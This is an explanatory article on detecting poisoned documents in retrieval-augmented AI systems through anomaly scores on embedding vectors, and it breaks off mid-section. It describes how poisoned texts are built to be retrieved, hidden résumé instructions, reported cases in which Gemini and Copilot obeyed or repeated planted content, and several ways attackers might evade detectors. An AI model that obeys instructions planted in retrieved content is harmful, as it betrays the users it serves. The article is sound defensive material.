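# Anomaly detection on embedding vectors in retrieval systems: how it works, what it must log and how it is tested

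## Retrieval by embedding and how it can be corrupted

Anomaly detection on embedding vectors is a security technique for AI systems that answer questions from a store of documents. These systems represent each text by an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that a model assigns so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. To answer a question, the system looks for stored vectors close to the question's vector, so anyone who can add a document can try to get it into the answers. Anomaly detection tries to find such documents by looking for vectors that lie in unusual places, form unusual groups or appear in search results unusually often.

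Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches texts relevant to a question and gives them to a language model along with the question. Companies use it for internal search, customer support and assistants because it lets a model draw on recent or private documents without retraining. Corpus poisoning means adding or altering documents so that the system retrieves them and its answers change.

### From document to answer

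Eric (2026) runs a small test in *向量資料庫與 Embedding 的安全議題*, a Chinese-language tutorial on vector database security. In the test, a fictional company gives customers of its "Enterprise Plus" plan 30 days to request a refund. A user asks how many days the refund window lasts.

Before the question arrives, the system splits each document into chunks, which it embeds, stores and retrieves individually. A long document yields many chunks, so one paragraph can be bad even if the rest of the document is sound. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector of fixed length (768 numbers in this test, none of which is meaningful to a reader by itself). A vector database stores the vector with an identifier and metadata, such as the chunk's source and the customer who owns it.

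When the question comes in, the system embeds it too, with the same model or with a second one trained alongside it, and compares the result with the stored vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a query vector $q$ and a chunk vector $d$ it is

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. In two dimensions, $q=(3,4)$ and $d=(4,3)$ give 24/25, or 0.96. Only direction affects the result, because the dot product is divided by the vectors' lengths. Some systems use the plain dot product, where a longer vector can score higher without pointing closer to the query's direction.

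The system ranks the chunks by this score and passes the k most similar ones, the top-k, to the language model, which writes the answer from them. Top-k selection sets no minimum score, so with k = 1 the system returns the best chunk even if nothing in the store is relevant. An attacker's chunk therefore only has to score higher than the k-th best legitimate one, and on subjects that the collection barely covers, a low score may be enough.

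In the refund test, the clean policy had a cosine similarity of 0.716 to the question. Eric then added an unapproved document that gave the window as 180 days and repeated the wording of the question. It scored 0.783 without any optimisation and took the only place in the results. A third document, which belonged to a different customer and gave 365 days, scored 0.805, but a filter on ownership kept it out of the ranking. The filter did not exclude the 180-day document because it carried the right customer's label. A false policy can score as high as a true one because cosine similarity only measures how well a chunk matches the question.

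### What a poisoned document has to do

Getting retrieved is only half of the attacker's job. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, set out the problem formally. The attacker picks a target question $Q$ and a target answer $R$, and can insert a few texts into the collection $D$. The attacker cannot read the collection or query the language model. In the harder "black-box" version the attacker cannot query the retriever or see its parameters either. A malicious text $P$ then has to meet two conditions:

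- The retrieval condition: $P$ must be among the top-k for $Q$, which requires an embedding close to that of the question.
- The generation condition: the language model must produce $R$ when $P$ reaches it as context. Zou and colleagues ask that $P$ manage this as the only context, on the reasoning that it will then probably also work when other texts stand beside it.

The conditions can conflict. A copy of the question would have a very high similarity score but contain no answer. Zou and colleagues resolve this by joining two passages, $P = S \oplus I$, where $I$ carries the false information and $S$ brings the whole text close to the question without weakening the effect of $I$.

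In the black-box setting, five malicious texts per target question produced the attacker's answer for 97% of the targets on Natural Questions, a standard set of search questions. The collection held 2,681,468 clean texts, so the malicious ones for any given question made up fewer than two in a million. Zou and colleagues mention that such texts could get in through edits to Wikipedia, fake news sites and insiders with access to a company's files. They cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

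Only the retrieval condition constrains where the vector can lie. The generation condition concerns what the text says and how the language model reacts to it, and a change from 30 days to 180 may hardly move the embedding. Unfortunately for detection, the retrieval condition puts the vector where a good answer to the question would also lie.

### What different documents leave in the vectors

How much a detector has to work with depends on what kind of document it is looking for.

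A document aimed at one question only needs to be close to that question. If the question is an ordinary one for the collection, the document's vector lands in a well-populated area and the system rarely retrieves it. The most likely sign of an attack is a group of vectors near the same point, such as when an attacker inserts five texts for the same question. However, being close enough to the question to be retrieved does not force these vectors to be close to each other. If two vectors each have cosine similarity $c$ to a question, their similarity to each other can be as low as $2c^2-1$, which is about 0.23 for the 0.783 in the refund example. Texts that also share phrasing and a false claim will still tend to form a tight group.

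A hub is a stored item that appears in the top-k results of unusually many different queries. Each query returns k chunks, so in a collection of N chunks the average chunk appears in a fraction k/N of the result lists, and a hub appears in far more. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a scanning tool from Cisco, describes earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, who used only 100 random queries to build a single item that ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test queries.

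If all vectors have length 1, the average similarity between an item and a set of queries equals the dot product of the item with the mean of the query vectors, and the item that maximises it points along that mean. A high average does not guarantee first place, since the item must still outrank the best genuine match for each query. The attacker therefore starts from the common direction and optimises from there. The 21,000 figure may not carry over to text, because Zhang and colleagues matched captions to images, and an attacker can adjust an image in tiny steps, while a text has to be made of words. Earlier attacks on text retrieval did achieve something similar with strings of meaningless characters. According to Zou and colleagues, though, these strings met the retrieval condition for many questions but never met the generation condition, because they could not make the language model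 give a chosen answer.

Hubs also arise without an attacker, because in high-dimensional data a few points are naturally the nearest neighbours of a great many others. A very general page may be a hub for this reason. An attacker can also build a hub for a single subject, such as medical advice, that dominates results on that subject but looks normal in statistics for the whole collection.

Some documents carry hidden instructions to the language model. The standard example is in *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks. A job applicant submits a résumé with white text on a white background that tells the model to recommend the candidate. Text extraction ignores the colour, so the instruction reaches the model. The chunk's vector mostly reflects the résumé text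 around the instruction, so it should lie among the vectors of other résumés. If chunking puts the instruction in a separate chunk, that chunk's vector should stand out much more, but it is also less likely to match a recruiter's question. Anomaly detection on embeddings is probably least effective against this kind of attack, and scanning for hidden text is the more obvious remedy.

Harmless documents can also look anomalous. A Portuguese manual in an English collection, a PDF with columns scrambled by the extraction software, or a page of part numbers may well lie further from everything else than any attack does. Specialists call these documents out-of-distribution, which means they are unlike what the collection normally holds, whether or not anyone meant harm. A batch of badly extracted PDFs can also form a tight group, much as a set of poisoned copies might. A detector that uses only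 vectors cannot determine intent, so it will flag many of these files. Flagging them doesn't stop an attacker, but it can still be useful because a scrambled PDF ought to be fixed.

### Incidents and the official description of the risk

Zenity Labs, a security research group, demonstrated an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial office assistant. According to Habler and colleagues, one crafted document made Copilot answer confidently with false facts chosen by the attacker. The attack follows the pattern described in PoisonedRAG, and the single document met both conditions.

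In the GeminiJack exploit, an attacker would hide instructions in a shared document, a calendar invitation or an email. When an employee's routine search later retrieved that item, Google's Gemini would carry out the instructions without the employee clicking on anything. Noma Security found the flaw in June 2025 in Gemini Enterprise, Google's set of corporate AI assistants, and in its Vertex AI Search platform, and told Google the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. According to Habler and colleagues, one shared document was enough to extract months of private emails and files. This was a researchers' demonstration, not a known theft. SC Media's *Google addresses 'GeminiJack' exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* reports that the flaw "could have enabled" one. Google has since fixed the flaw.

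Both cases are good evidence that corrupted retrieval can do damage, but much weaker evidence for the value of anomaly detection. Habler and colleagues cite them as motivation, but their tool is for attacks built in the vector space, and the planted document in each case could have had an ordinary vector.

OWASP lists the general problem in its 2026 ranking of risks for applications built on large language models, as LLM09, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses. The entry treats the vector layer as a trust boundary, in Eric's paraphrase, and it covers a good deal more than poisoned answers:

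- leaks between customers who share a database
- reconstruction of a text from its embedding
- poisoning at retrieval time
- jamming, which means interference with retrieval
- inference about whether a given document is in the store
- poisoning of caches and of the software that removes duplicates

*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security company Invicti, describes the scope as unchanged from the 2025 entry, but several of these items are not in the older text, which had five headings. One was data poisoning, which OWASP said could be intentional or unintentional. Anomaly detection addresses the poisoning items and perhaps jamming, but not leaks or reconstruction, for which the remedy is access control.

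The entry fell from eighth place to ninth. The drop is weak evidence of how serious the risk is, because a vote among practitioners determines three-quarters of the ranking and 7,714 recorded incidents determine the rest.

A separate OWASP list covers AI agents, systems that plan and act over many steps, and its entry ASI06 is Memory and Context Poisoning. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* summarises it as the poisoning of RAG stores, memory or context windows to plant false knowledge or trigger hidden behaviour. Persistence is the new problem compared with a question-answering system. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), written by a co-lead of the entry, describes the core issue as an agent that takes in untrusted input and then carries it forward. An agent may write to its own store, so a poisoned text can lead to further stored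 texts that no outsider submitted. The harm may also come long after the planting, which gives a periodic scan some time to work and makes records of what entered the store, and when, more valuable.

### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each chunk an anomaly score, a number for how unusual it is, and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. Suppose a collection has 10,010 chunks, of which 10 are harmful, and a detector produces this result:

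| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 100 | 108 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 9,900 | 9,902 |
| Total | 10 | 10,000 | 10,010 |

Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of harmful documents that the detector flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless documents that it flags, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are harmful, here 8 of 108, or about 7%. A reviewer would therefore open about 13 documents for each harmful one found. When harmful documents are rare enough, even a small false positive rate produces more false alarms than real finds.

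Unlike these figures, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful document above a random harmless one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. AUROC is convenient for comparing methods, but it is easy to read too much into a high value. If each of the ten harmful chunks outscored exactly 99% of the harmless ones, the AUROC would be 0.99, but a reviewer would still have to look through 100 harmless chunks to catch all ten.

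Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the whole RAG system gives the answer the attacker wanted. High recall does not guarantee a low attack success rate. Suppose the ten harmful chunks above are five copies for each of two questions, and the detector misses one copy for each. It has caught 80% of the harmful chunks, but if one copy is enough to reach the top-k and change the answer, both attacks still succeed. If both missed chunks were for the same question and the other eight were removed, one attack would fail. Recall is 80% in both cases, so reporting it alone would hide the difference in attack success.

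### Four views of what the vectors reveal

Researchers disagree about which signals, if any, reveal a poisoned document. Some expect a text engineered to match a question to lie measurably apart from the rest of the collection, so that a good enough distance measure will find it. Others look for clusters of similar texts, because attackers tend to insert several for the same purpose and these resemble each other more than honest documents do. Habler and colleagues count how many unrelated queries retrieve each document, since a hub works only by appearing in the results for many of them. Sceptics argue that a fluent and relevant false document can look normal on all of these measures, so a defence has to examine what the text says, where it came from and how it changes the answer.

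## Measuring how far a document lies from the rest of the collection

A poisoned document is expected to lie apart from the others because it has to meet both the retrieval and generation conditions. Honest authors don't write under those constraints, so the result should look odd in some way. For instance, few textbook paragraphs open with a full exam question. An embedding reflects style and format as well as subject, so some of this oddness should appear in the vector even if the subject is ordinary for the collection.

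An attacker who wants one document to be retrieved for many questions has to mix subjects, which should make the document even more unusual. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) describes this in a system that retrieves policy rules for networked battlefield devices. The poisoned rules combined vocabulary from all three of the system's rule categories, so their vectors were about equally far from the members of each category, while a legitimate rule's vector was close to the members of its own category.

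Position scores are also easy to compute, because the vectors already exist and the calculation needs no attack examples or language model. It can run before any user sees the document.

### Distance from the centre and from the neighbours

The simplest score is the distance from the centroid, the average of all N vectors in the collection:

$$\bar{x}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_i,\qquad s(x)=1-\cos(x,\bar{x})$$

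Distance from the centroid suits a collection with one subject. If half the documents are about tax and half about medicine, the centroid lies between the two groups, where there may be no documents, and an unrelated text embedded there would be scored as the least anomalous.

In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) tested the centroid score on poisoned documents optimised to match a target question. The best F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect detector) was 0.182 among Wikipedia articles and 0.014 among 67,941 posts from a security forum. A detector that caught every poisoned document but raised nine false alarms for each one would also score 0.182. The forum result is unsurprising because the planted texts covered topics such as bypassing authentication, which much of the forum also discusses.

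A score based on neighbours copes better with several subjects. The k-th neighbour distance is

$$s_k(x)=\lVert x-x_{(k)}\rVert$$

where $x_{(k)}$ is the k-th closest stored vector to $x$. (This k has nothing to do with the k of top-k.) For vectors of length 1, Euclidean distance ranks pairs exactly as cosine similarity does, because $\lVert x-y\rVert^2=2-2\cos(x,y)$. Xiao and Fan (2025) set k to 3 in *Text-ADBench*, a benchmark of anomaly detectors on text embeddings. With that value, five near-identical poisoned texts in the same store would hide one another, since the third neighbour of each would be another of the five. Comparing new documents only with a clean reference set avoids this.

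Neighbour distance still penalises subjects that the collection covers thinly. The local outlier factor (LOF) corrects for this by comparing the density around a document with the density around its neighbours. Let $N_k(x)$ be the k nearest neighbours of $x$, and $d_k(o)$ the distance from a neighbour $o$ to its own k-th neighbour. The calculation has three steps:

$$\mathrm{reach}_k(x,o)=\max\{d_k(o),\lVert x-o\rVert\}$$

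$$\mathrm{lrd}_k(x)=\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(x)}\mathrm{reach}_k(x,o)\right)^{-1}$$

$$\mathrm{LOF}_k(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(x)}\frac{\mathrm{lrd}_k(o)}{\mathrm{lrd}_k(x)}$$

The first line stops very small distances from producing enormous densities. The second turns the average distance into a local density, and the third divides the neighbours' density by the document's own. If a chunk lies 0.3 from its neighbours and documents on that subject usually lie 0.1 apart, its LOF is about 3. If they usually lie 0.3 apart, its LOF is about 1, which is normal. *Methodological Framework for Quantifying Semantic Test Coverage in RAG Systems* (2025) uses LOF to discard test questions that have little to do with the documents.

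### Isolation Forest and HDBSCAN

Isolation Forest needs no distances. It picks a coordinate at random, cuts the data at a random value of that coordinate, and repeats this within each part until every point is alone. Unusual points tend to end up alone after few cuts. Over many such trees, with $h(x)$ the number of cuts needed to isolate $x$ in one tree, the score is

$$s(x)=2^{-\overline{h(x)}/c(n)},\qquad c(n)=2H_{n-1}-\frac{2(n-1)}{n}$$

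Here $n$ is the number of points per tree, $H_{n-1}$ is the sum $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac{1}{n-1}$, and $c(n)$ is roughly the number of cuts it takes to isolate an average point. With 256 points, $c(n)$ is about 10.2. A text that takes that many cuts scores 0.5, and one that takes four scores 0.76. Each cut uses a single coordinate, but the differences that make a text unusual are usually spread over hundreds of them, so the method is probably not very sensitive for embeddings.

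HDBSCAN is a clustering algorithm that leaves some points out of every cluster, and a detector can treat these "noise points" as anomalies. It first computes each point's core distance, which is the distance to its k-th neighbour. It then replaces the distance between two points with the largest of their two core distances and the actual distance between them, which moves points in sparse areas farther from all others. Next it joins all points into a tree with the shortest total length and removes the links from longest to shortest, splitting the collection into groups. Groups that reach a minimum size and persist over a wide range of link lengths become clusters, and the remaining points are noise. If the minimum size is five, five poisoned copies can qualify as a cluster and no longer be flagged as anomalies.

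### Mahalanobis distance

Euclidean distance treats all directions alike, but a collection may vary widely in one direction and hardly at all in another. Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. With $\mu$ the mean of the reference documents and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, it is

$$D(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

If a collection has two uncorrelated dimensions with mean zero and variances 4 and 0.01, their standard deviations are 2 and 0.1. The point (2, 0) has Euclidean distance 2 from the mean and Mahalanobis distance $\sqrt{4/4}=1$. The point (0, 0.5) has Euclidean distance 0.5 and Mahalanobis distance $\sqrt{0.25/0.01}=5$. The second point is four times closer to the mean but far more unusual, because documents almost never lie that far from the mean in that direction.

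In general the squared distance is a sum over the directions $u_i$ in which the data vary independently, each divided by its variance $\lambda_i$:

$$D^2(x)=\sum_i\frac{\left(u_i^{T}(x-\mu)\right)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, point out that Mahalanobis distance gives the most weight to the directions with the least variance. In one of the image models they tested, most of the detector's success came from these directions.

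Unfortunately, small variances are also the hardest to estimate. With 768 dimensions the covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries. If the defender has 500 reference documents, the sample covariance $S$ shows variation in at most 499 directions. In the other 269 the estimated variance is exactly zero, and the formula divides by it. The usual remedy is to shrink the estimate towards a simple matrix:

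$$\Sigma_\beta=(1-\beta)\,S+\beta\,\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(S)}{d}\,I$$

$\mathrm{Tr}(S)/d$ is the average variance over the $d$ dimensions, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Every variance moves a fraction β of the way to the average, so none stays at zero. But with too much shrinkage, the distance can barely separate unusual points from ordinary ones. In the two-dimensional example, the average variance is 2.005. With β = 0.001, the unusual point still has a distance of 4.6, but with β = 0.1 it has 1.09, hardly more than the ordinary point's 1.03.

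A collection that covers many subjects has no single meaningful mean or covariance, so a local version of the method estimates both from the documents near the one being tested.

### Near-perfect detection in medical question answering

Xian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, report the best results for this approach. They began with an attack. It appends the text that the attacker wants retrieved, $T$, to a question $q$, and inserts the combined text $q\oplus T$ into the corpus. They ran it in 225 set-ups, from every combination of:

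- three medical corpora: textbooks, the clinical reference StatPearls, and about 2 million abstracts from PubMed
- three embedding models: Contriever (general), SPECTER (scientific) and MedCPT (biomedical)
- five sets of medical questions
- five kinds of inserted text, such as invented personal details and invented diagnoses

The poisoned document ranked in the top two results for 58% to 100% of questions, depending on the set-up. When GPT-4 rephrased the questions so that they no longer matched the attacker's wording, the rates in the textbook corpus were still 52% to 98%.

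To explain this, Xian and colleagues measured how the embedding moves when someone appends $T$ to $q$. The shift was nearly perpendicular to the question's own embedding, at angles of 92 to 99 degrees. If $f$ is the embedding model and $v$ the shift, then

$$f(q)^{T}f(q\oplus T)\approx f(q)^{T}f(q)+f(q)^{T}v\approx f(q)^{T}f(q)$$

With the plain dot product, the poisoned document thus scores about as high as a copy of the question would. Under cosine similarity, a shift as long as the question's vector would lower the score from 1 to 0.71. The poisoned document might still rank above genuine documents, because those matched the questions rather badly. With Contriever, the five best textbook passages lay about 70 degrees from the question, a cosine of 0.34.

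Xian and colleagues reason that if the poisoned document is close to the question while the clean documents are nearly perpendicular to the question, then the poisoned document is also nearly perpendicular to the clean ones. A distance that reflects how the clean documents are distributed should therefore reveal it. The defender collects an anchor set of clean documents that belong to the questions to be protected. The detector computes the mean and shrunken covariance of their embeddings and flags any new document whose squared Mahalanobis distance exceeds the 95th percentile of the anchors' own distances.

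With MedCPT and SPECTER, the detector caught over 98% of poisoned documents, while a check on vector length caught fewer than half. With Contriever, both methods caught over 95%, probably because Contriever gives longer texts longer vectors. The detector also flagged more than 95% of texts from the PoisonedRAG attack. The amount of shrinkage had little effect, with detection at 99% for β = 0.001 and between 95% and 98% for β = 0.2.

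### Whether the result needs badly matching documents

"Nearly perpendicular" overstates an angle of 70 degrees, and it is wrong for MedCPT, where the angle between a question and its best clean passages averaged 41 to 53 degrees (cosines of 0.60 to 0.75). Detection with MedCPT was still as good as with any other model. Poor matches between questions and clean documents therefore can't fully explain why the detector works, although they help explain why the attack does.

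The detector will respond to any consistent difference from the anchors, and the experiment contains at least two others. The inserted text differs in subject, since much of it does not belong in a medical corpus. Examples include a student called Bob with an email address and phone number, and a Dutch holiday on which people wear purple. It also differs in format, since every poisoned document begins with a complete question, unlike most textbook passages.

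The PoisonedRAG result counts against the first explanation, because those texts are about the question they target. It is weaker evidence against the second, because the malicious text in the black-box version of PoisonedRAG also starts with the question. The detector could therefore still be mostly recognising pasted questions. A simple control would be to paste questions in front of genuine textbook passages and count how many the detector flags. If it flagged most of them, an attacker could presumably evade detection by rewriting the question as a statement.

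The result also seems unlikely to carry over unchanged to collections whose honest documents match questions well. For example, a company's help pages are often titled with the customer's question. In Eric's refund test, the true policy lay 44 degrees from the question and the false one 39, a much smaller gap than in the textbooks. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) instead warns that, because poisoned documents lie close to the query, a classifier based only on embeddings may confuse them with relevant clean ones.

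The defence is also limited to the questions that somebody thought to list, because anchors belong to particular questions. This may be acceptable for a hospital with a few hundred critical questions, but less so for a general search tool.

### Documents that are merely out of place

Research on out-of-distribution detection shows more broadly what position scores can find, because it has far more test data than research on poisoning. Xiao and Fan built twelve tests from ordinary text collections by labelling one class of document normal and another anomalous. They ran each detector on up to 33 embeddings of every collection. The table gives the mean AUROC across the embeddings, then the AUROC for the best embedding.

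| Detector | Wikipedia entries of another class | Spam among text messages | Negative film reviews among positive ones | Average of 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-th neighbour distance | 0.935 / 0.999 | 0.746 / 0.946 | 0.568 / 0.734 | 0.777 / 0.907 |
| LOF | 0.947 / 0.999 | 0.774 / 0.936 | 0.543 / 0.647 | 0.783 / 0.882 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.836 / 0.959 | 0.723 / 0.928 | 0.482 / 0.547 | 0.680 / 0.805 |

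The second figures overstate what a defender could achieve, because a defender without labelled attacks would not know which embedding to choose. Position scores are still clearly very good at finding documents on the wrong subject, but they are close to guessing when the subject stays the same and the opinion is reversed. A refund policy with a changed number is much more like the film reviews than the misplaced Wikipedia entries. Xiao and Fan also found that neural-network detectors did no better than these older methods on embeddings from large language models.

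Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, found a similar gradient for Mahalanobis distance. Their model summarised BBC news articles, and they set the threshold so that 95% of unseen BBC articles would pass. The detector missed only 0.2% of chat dialogues and 2% of Reddit posts. It missed far more news from other publishers, which was closer to the BBC articles: 64% of articles from a mixed set of newspapers and 92% of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

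Hofmann and colleagues attribute part of this to averaging. A text's vector is often the mean of the vectors of its tokens (words or pieces of words), and very different texts can have the same mean. In their toy example, normal texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while anomalous texts have tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0). AP-OOD replaces the plain mean with learned weights and missed only 13% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles. On translation, the share missed fell only from 77% to 70%. Scoring tokens might also help detect hidden instructions like the one in the résumé. However, most vector databases keep one vector per chunk, so the detector would have to run before the token vectors are discarded.

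Harmful content does not reliably lie far from the rest of the collection either. In *Trust The Typical* (2026), neighbour distance reached an AUROC of about 0.80 to 0.84 on toxic text, but its false positive rate was typically above 80% at the standard 95% true positive rate. The AUROC for Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.22 to 0.73. A value well below 0.5 means the toxic texts mostly lay closer to the mean than the harmless ones.

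The choice of embedding model may matter as much as the choice of score. Janiak and colleagues found that the same Mahalanobis detector could succeed on one pretrained model and fail on another. They worked with images, so the details may differ for text, but Xiao and Fan also found that no embedding was best on every collection. A defender who swaps the embedding model to improve search should therefore retest the detector.

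### Where the threshold comes from

None of these scores has a natural cut-off, so defenders usually set one from the scores of documents they believe to be clean. Xian and colleagues chose the 95th percentile, so 5% of the anchors themselves would raise an alert. New clean documents will probably raise alerts more often, because the mean and covariance were calculated from the anchors and fit them better than they fit new documents. Hofmann and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the threshold on clean texts that were not used to fit the detector.

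Estimating a strict threshold requires many clean documents. In a set of 500, 25 lie above the 95th percentile, which is enough for a rough estimate. On average only 0.5 lie above the 99.9th percentile, so 500 documents are too few to estimate that threshold with any accuracy.

Operators can instead set the threshold from the alert budget, the fraction of a collection that reviewers have time to inspect. If 10,000 chunks arrive each day and reviewers can open 50, the threshold should be the 99.5th percentile of recent scores. This sets the workload but not the recall. To measure recall, someone must plant test attacks and count how many score above the threshold.

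Unusually low scores should also trigger an alert. If embeddings followed a normal distribution in 768 dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance would average 768 with a standard deviation of about 39, so a vector exactly at the mean would be extraordinary. Real embeddings are less regular, but a vector very close to the mean is still unusual. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) describes an attack that constructs vectors directly and then assigns text to them. One version places the vectors near cluster centres, where a detector that flags only large distances would rate them as the most normal in the store. The attack requires write access to the vector database, which someone who can only submit documents doesn't have.

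### Testing a whole batch at once

A change too small to see in any one document can be obvious in the average of a few hundred. If every new vector moved by 0.2 standard deviations in the same direction, no single document would look odd. But the mean of 400 documents has a standard error of only 0.05 standard deviations, so the shift would be four standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) uses this to find suspicious traffic in which each query is plausible by itself.

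One way to compare two batches is to put the difference of their means into the Mahalanobis formula, again with a shrunken covariance. *Beyond frequency measures* (2026) uses this, under the name of a regularised Hotelling statistic, to measure how the meaning of scientific terms changes over time. It misses changes that leave the mean where it was, such as a batch that splits into two groups on either side of it. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the whole distributions. For an old batch $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and a new batch $y_1,\dots,y_n$,

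$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}\kappa(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\kappa(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}\kappa(x_i,y_j)$$

The kernel κ measures similarity, commonly as $\kappa(u,v)=\exp(-\lVert u-v\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) sets σ² to the median squared distance between pairs. The first two terms are the average similarity within each batch and the last is the similarity between the batches, so the result grows as the batches differ more.

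To judge whether an MMD value is large, a permutation test pools the two batches, divides the pool at random many times and recomputes the MMD each time. The p-value is the share of random divisions that give a difference at least as large as the real one. *CondRelBench* (2026) applied the test to texts from PubMed, texts from Reddit and synthetic texts, and found that each pair differed, with an adjusted p-value of 0.002997. A test with 1,000 random divisions gives this value when none of them produces a difference as large as the real one and the result is corrected for three comparisons.

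Plain MMD compares every pair of documents and repeats the work for each permutation. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) reduces the computation by splitting the data into small batches and running a t-test on the distances between them. Nearest-neighbour tests, which *ASK-NN* (2026) develops for text, instead check how often a document's nearest neighbour belongs to the other batch. If the two batches come from the same source, this should happen about as often as chance predicts.

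Batch tests are good for detecting that a new department has started uploading files, or that an extraction program has begun to scramble them. They can also reveal a changed embedding model. If a supplier replaces the model with one that has the same number of dimensions, nothing crashes, but new vectors are no longer comparable with old ones, and every stored mean, covariance and threshold is out of date. Embedding a fixed set of texts every day and comparing the vectors with the previous day's is a more direct way to detect a changed model.

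Tests that compare a whole batch with the old distribution are poor at finding a handful of poisoned documents. If a share ε of the batch is poisoned and the rest comes from the old distribution, the expected difference, measured as MMD², is ε² times that of a wholly poisoned batch. Ten poisoned chunks among 10,000 give ε = 0.001, so the expected difference is a millionth of that of a wholly poisoned batch, far below the random variation between two clean batches.

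### Checking documents as they arrive

Ingestion, when the system embeds and stores a new chunk, is a natural time to compute position scores. The defender then knows the chunk's vector, text and source, and can compare it with everything already in the collection. Most importantly, the system can hold back a suspicious chunk before it affects any answer, provided it scores the chunk before making it searchable. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) notes that continuous ingestion creates intervals in which users are exposed to documents that nobody has vetted. If documents become searchable in the morning but are only scored by a nightly job, a malicious one can affect answers for most of a day.

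During ingestion, the system can find out which questions will retrieve a chunk only by testing it against recorded or invented ones. It also cannot compare the chunk with related ones that arrive later. If an attacker submits five copies over five weeks, the first has no suspicious neighbours when it is checked, and only a repeated scan of the whole store would reveal the group. An ingestion check also misses changes that someone later makes to a vector in the database.

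Some defences therefore score documents again at retrieval, when the question is known. The battlefield-rules system places its detectors between the retriever and the language model. *RAGSentinel* (2026) gives each of the k retrieved documents a "consensus distance" and passes on only a trusted set. Such a check has to run on every query, and because k is often below ten, it has very few documents to compare.

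## Looking for groups of documents that lie unusually close together

A check at retrieval has only a handful of documents to compare, but these may be enough if an attacker planted several of them. Planting several can make an attack succeed more often. In *EcoSafeRAG*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the PoisonedRAG attack against the language model Llama 3. On Natural Questions, the model gave the attacker's answer 58% of the time with one planted document per question and 85% with five. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from two Wikipedia articles, the figures were 51% and 77%.

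The five documents all have to match the same question and support the same false answer, and the attacker often generates them with one prompt to one language model. Legitimate documents come from different authors, and many only touch on the question. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.976 among poisoned passages and 0.309 among legitimate ones on MS MARCO, a set of web search questions. A check based on this difference flags a document when its neighbours are too close, whereas most position scores flag a document when its neighbours are too far away.

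### Clustering five documents

Suppose a question about refunds retrieves five documents. An attacker planted P1, P2 and P3, and H1 and H2 are honest. Their cosine similarities, invented for this example, are:

| | P1 | P2 | P3 | H1 | H2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| P2 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| P3 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| H1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.68 |
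| H2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1 |

Agglomerative clustering starts with each document in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. With average linkage, the distance between two groups is the average distance over all pairs with one document from each group. For vectors of length 1, the similarities 0.92, 0.68 and 0.50 correspond to Euclidean distances of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0. The algorithm therefore merges P1 and P2 at distance 0.4 and adds P3 at the same distance. It would merge H1 and H2 at 0.8 and the two resulting groups at 1.0.

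The result depends on the distance threshold at which merging stops. At 0.6, the planted documents form a cluster and each legitimate document stays alone. At 0.9, the legitimate documents also form their own cluster, and above 1.0 all five documents merge into one. No single threshold suits every question, because legitimate documents on a narrow subject may lie much closer together than those on a broad one.

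### Splitting the similarity graph

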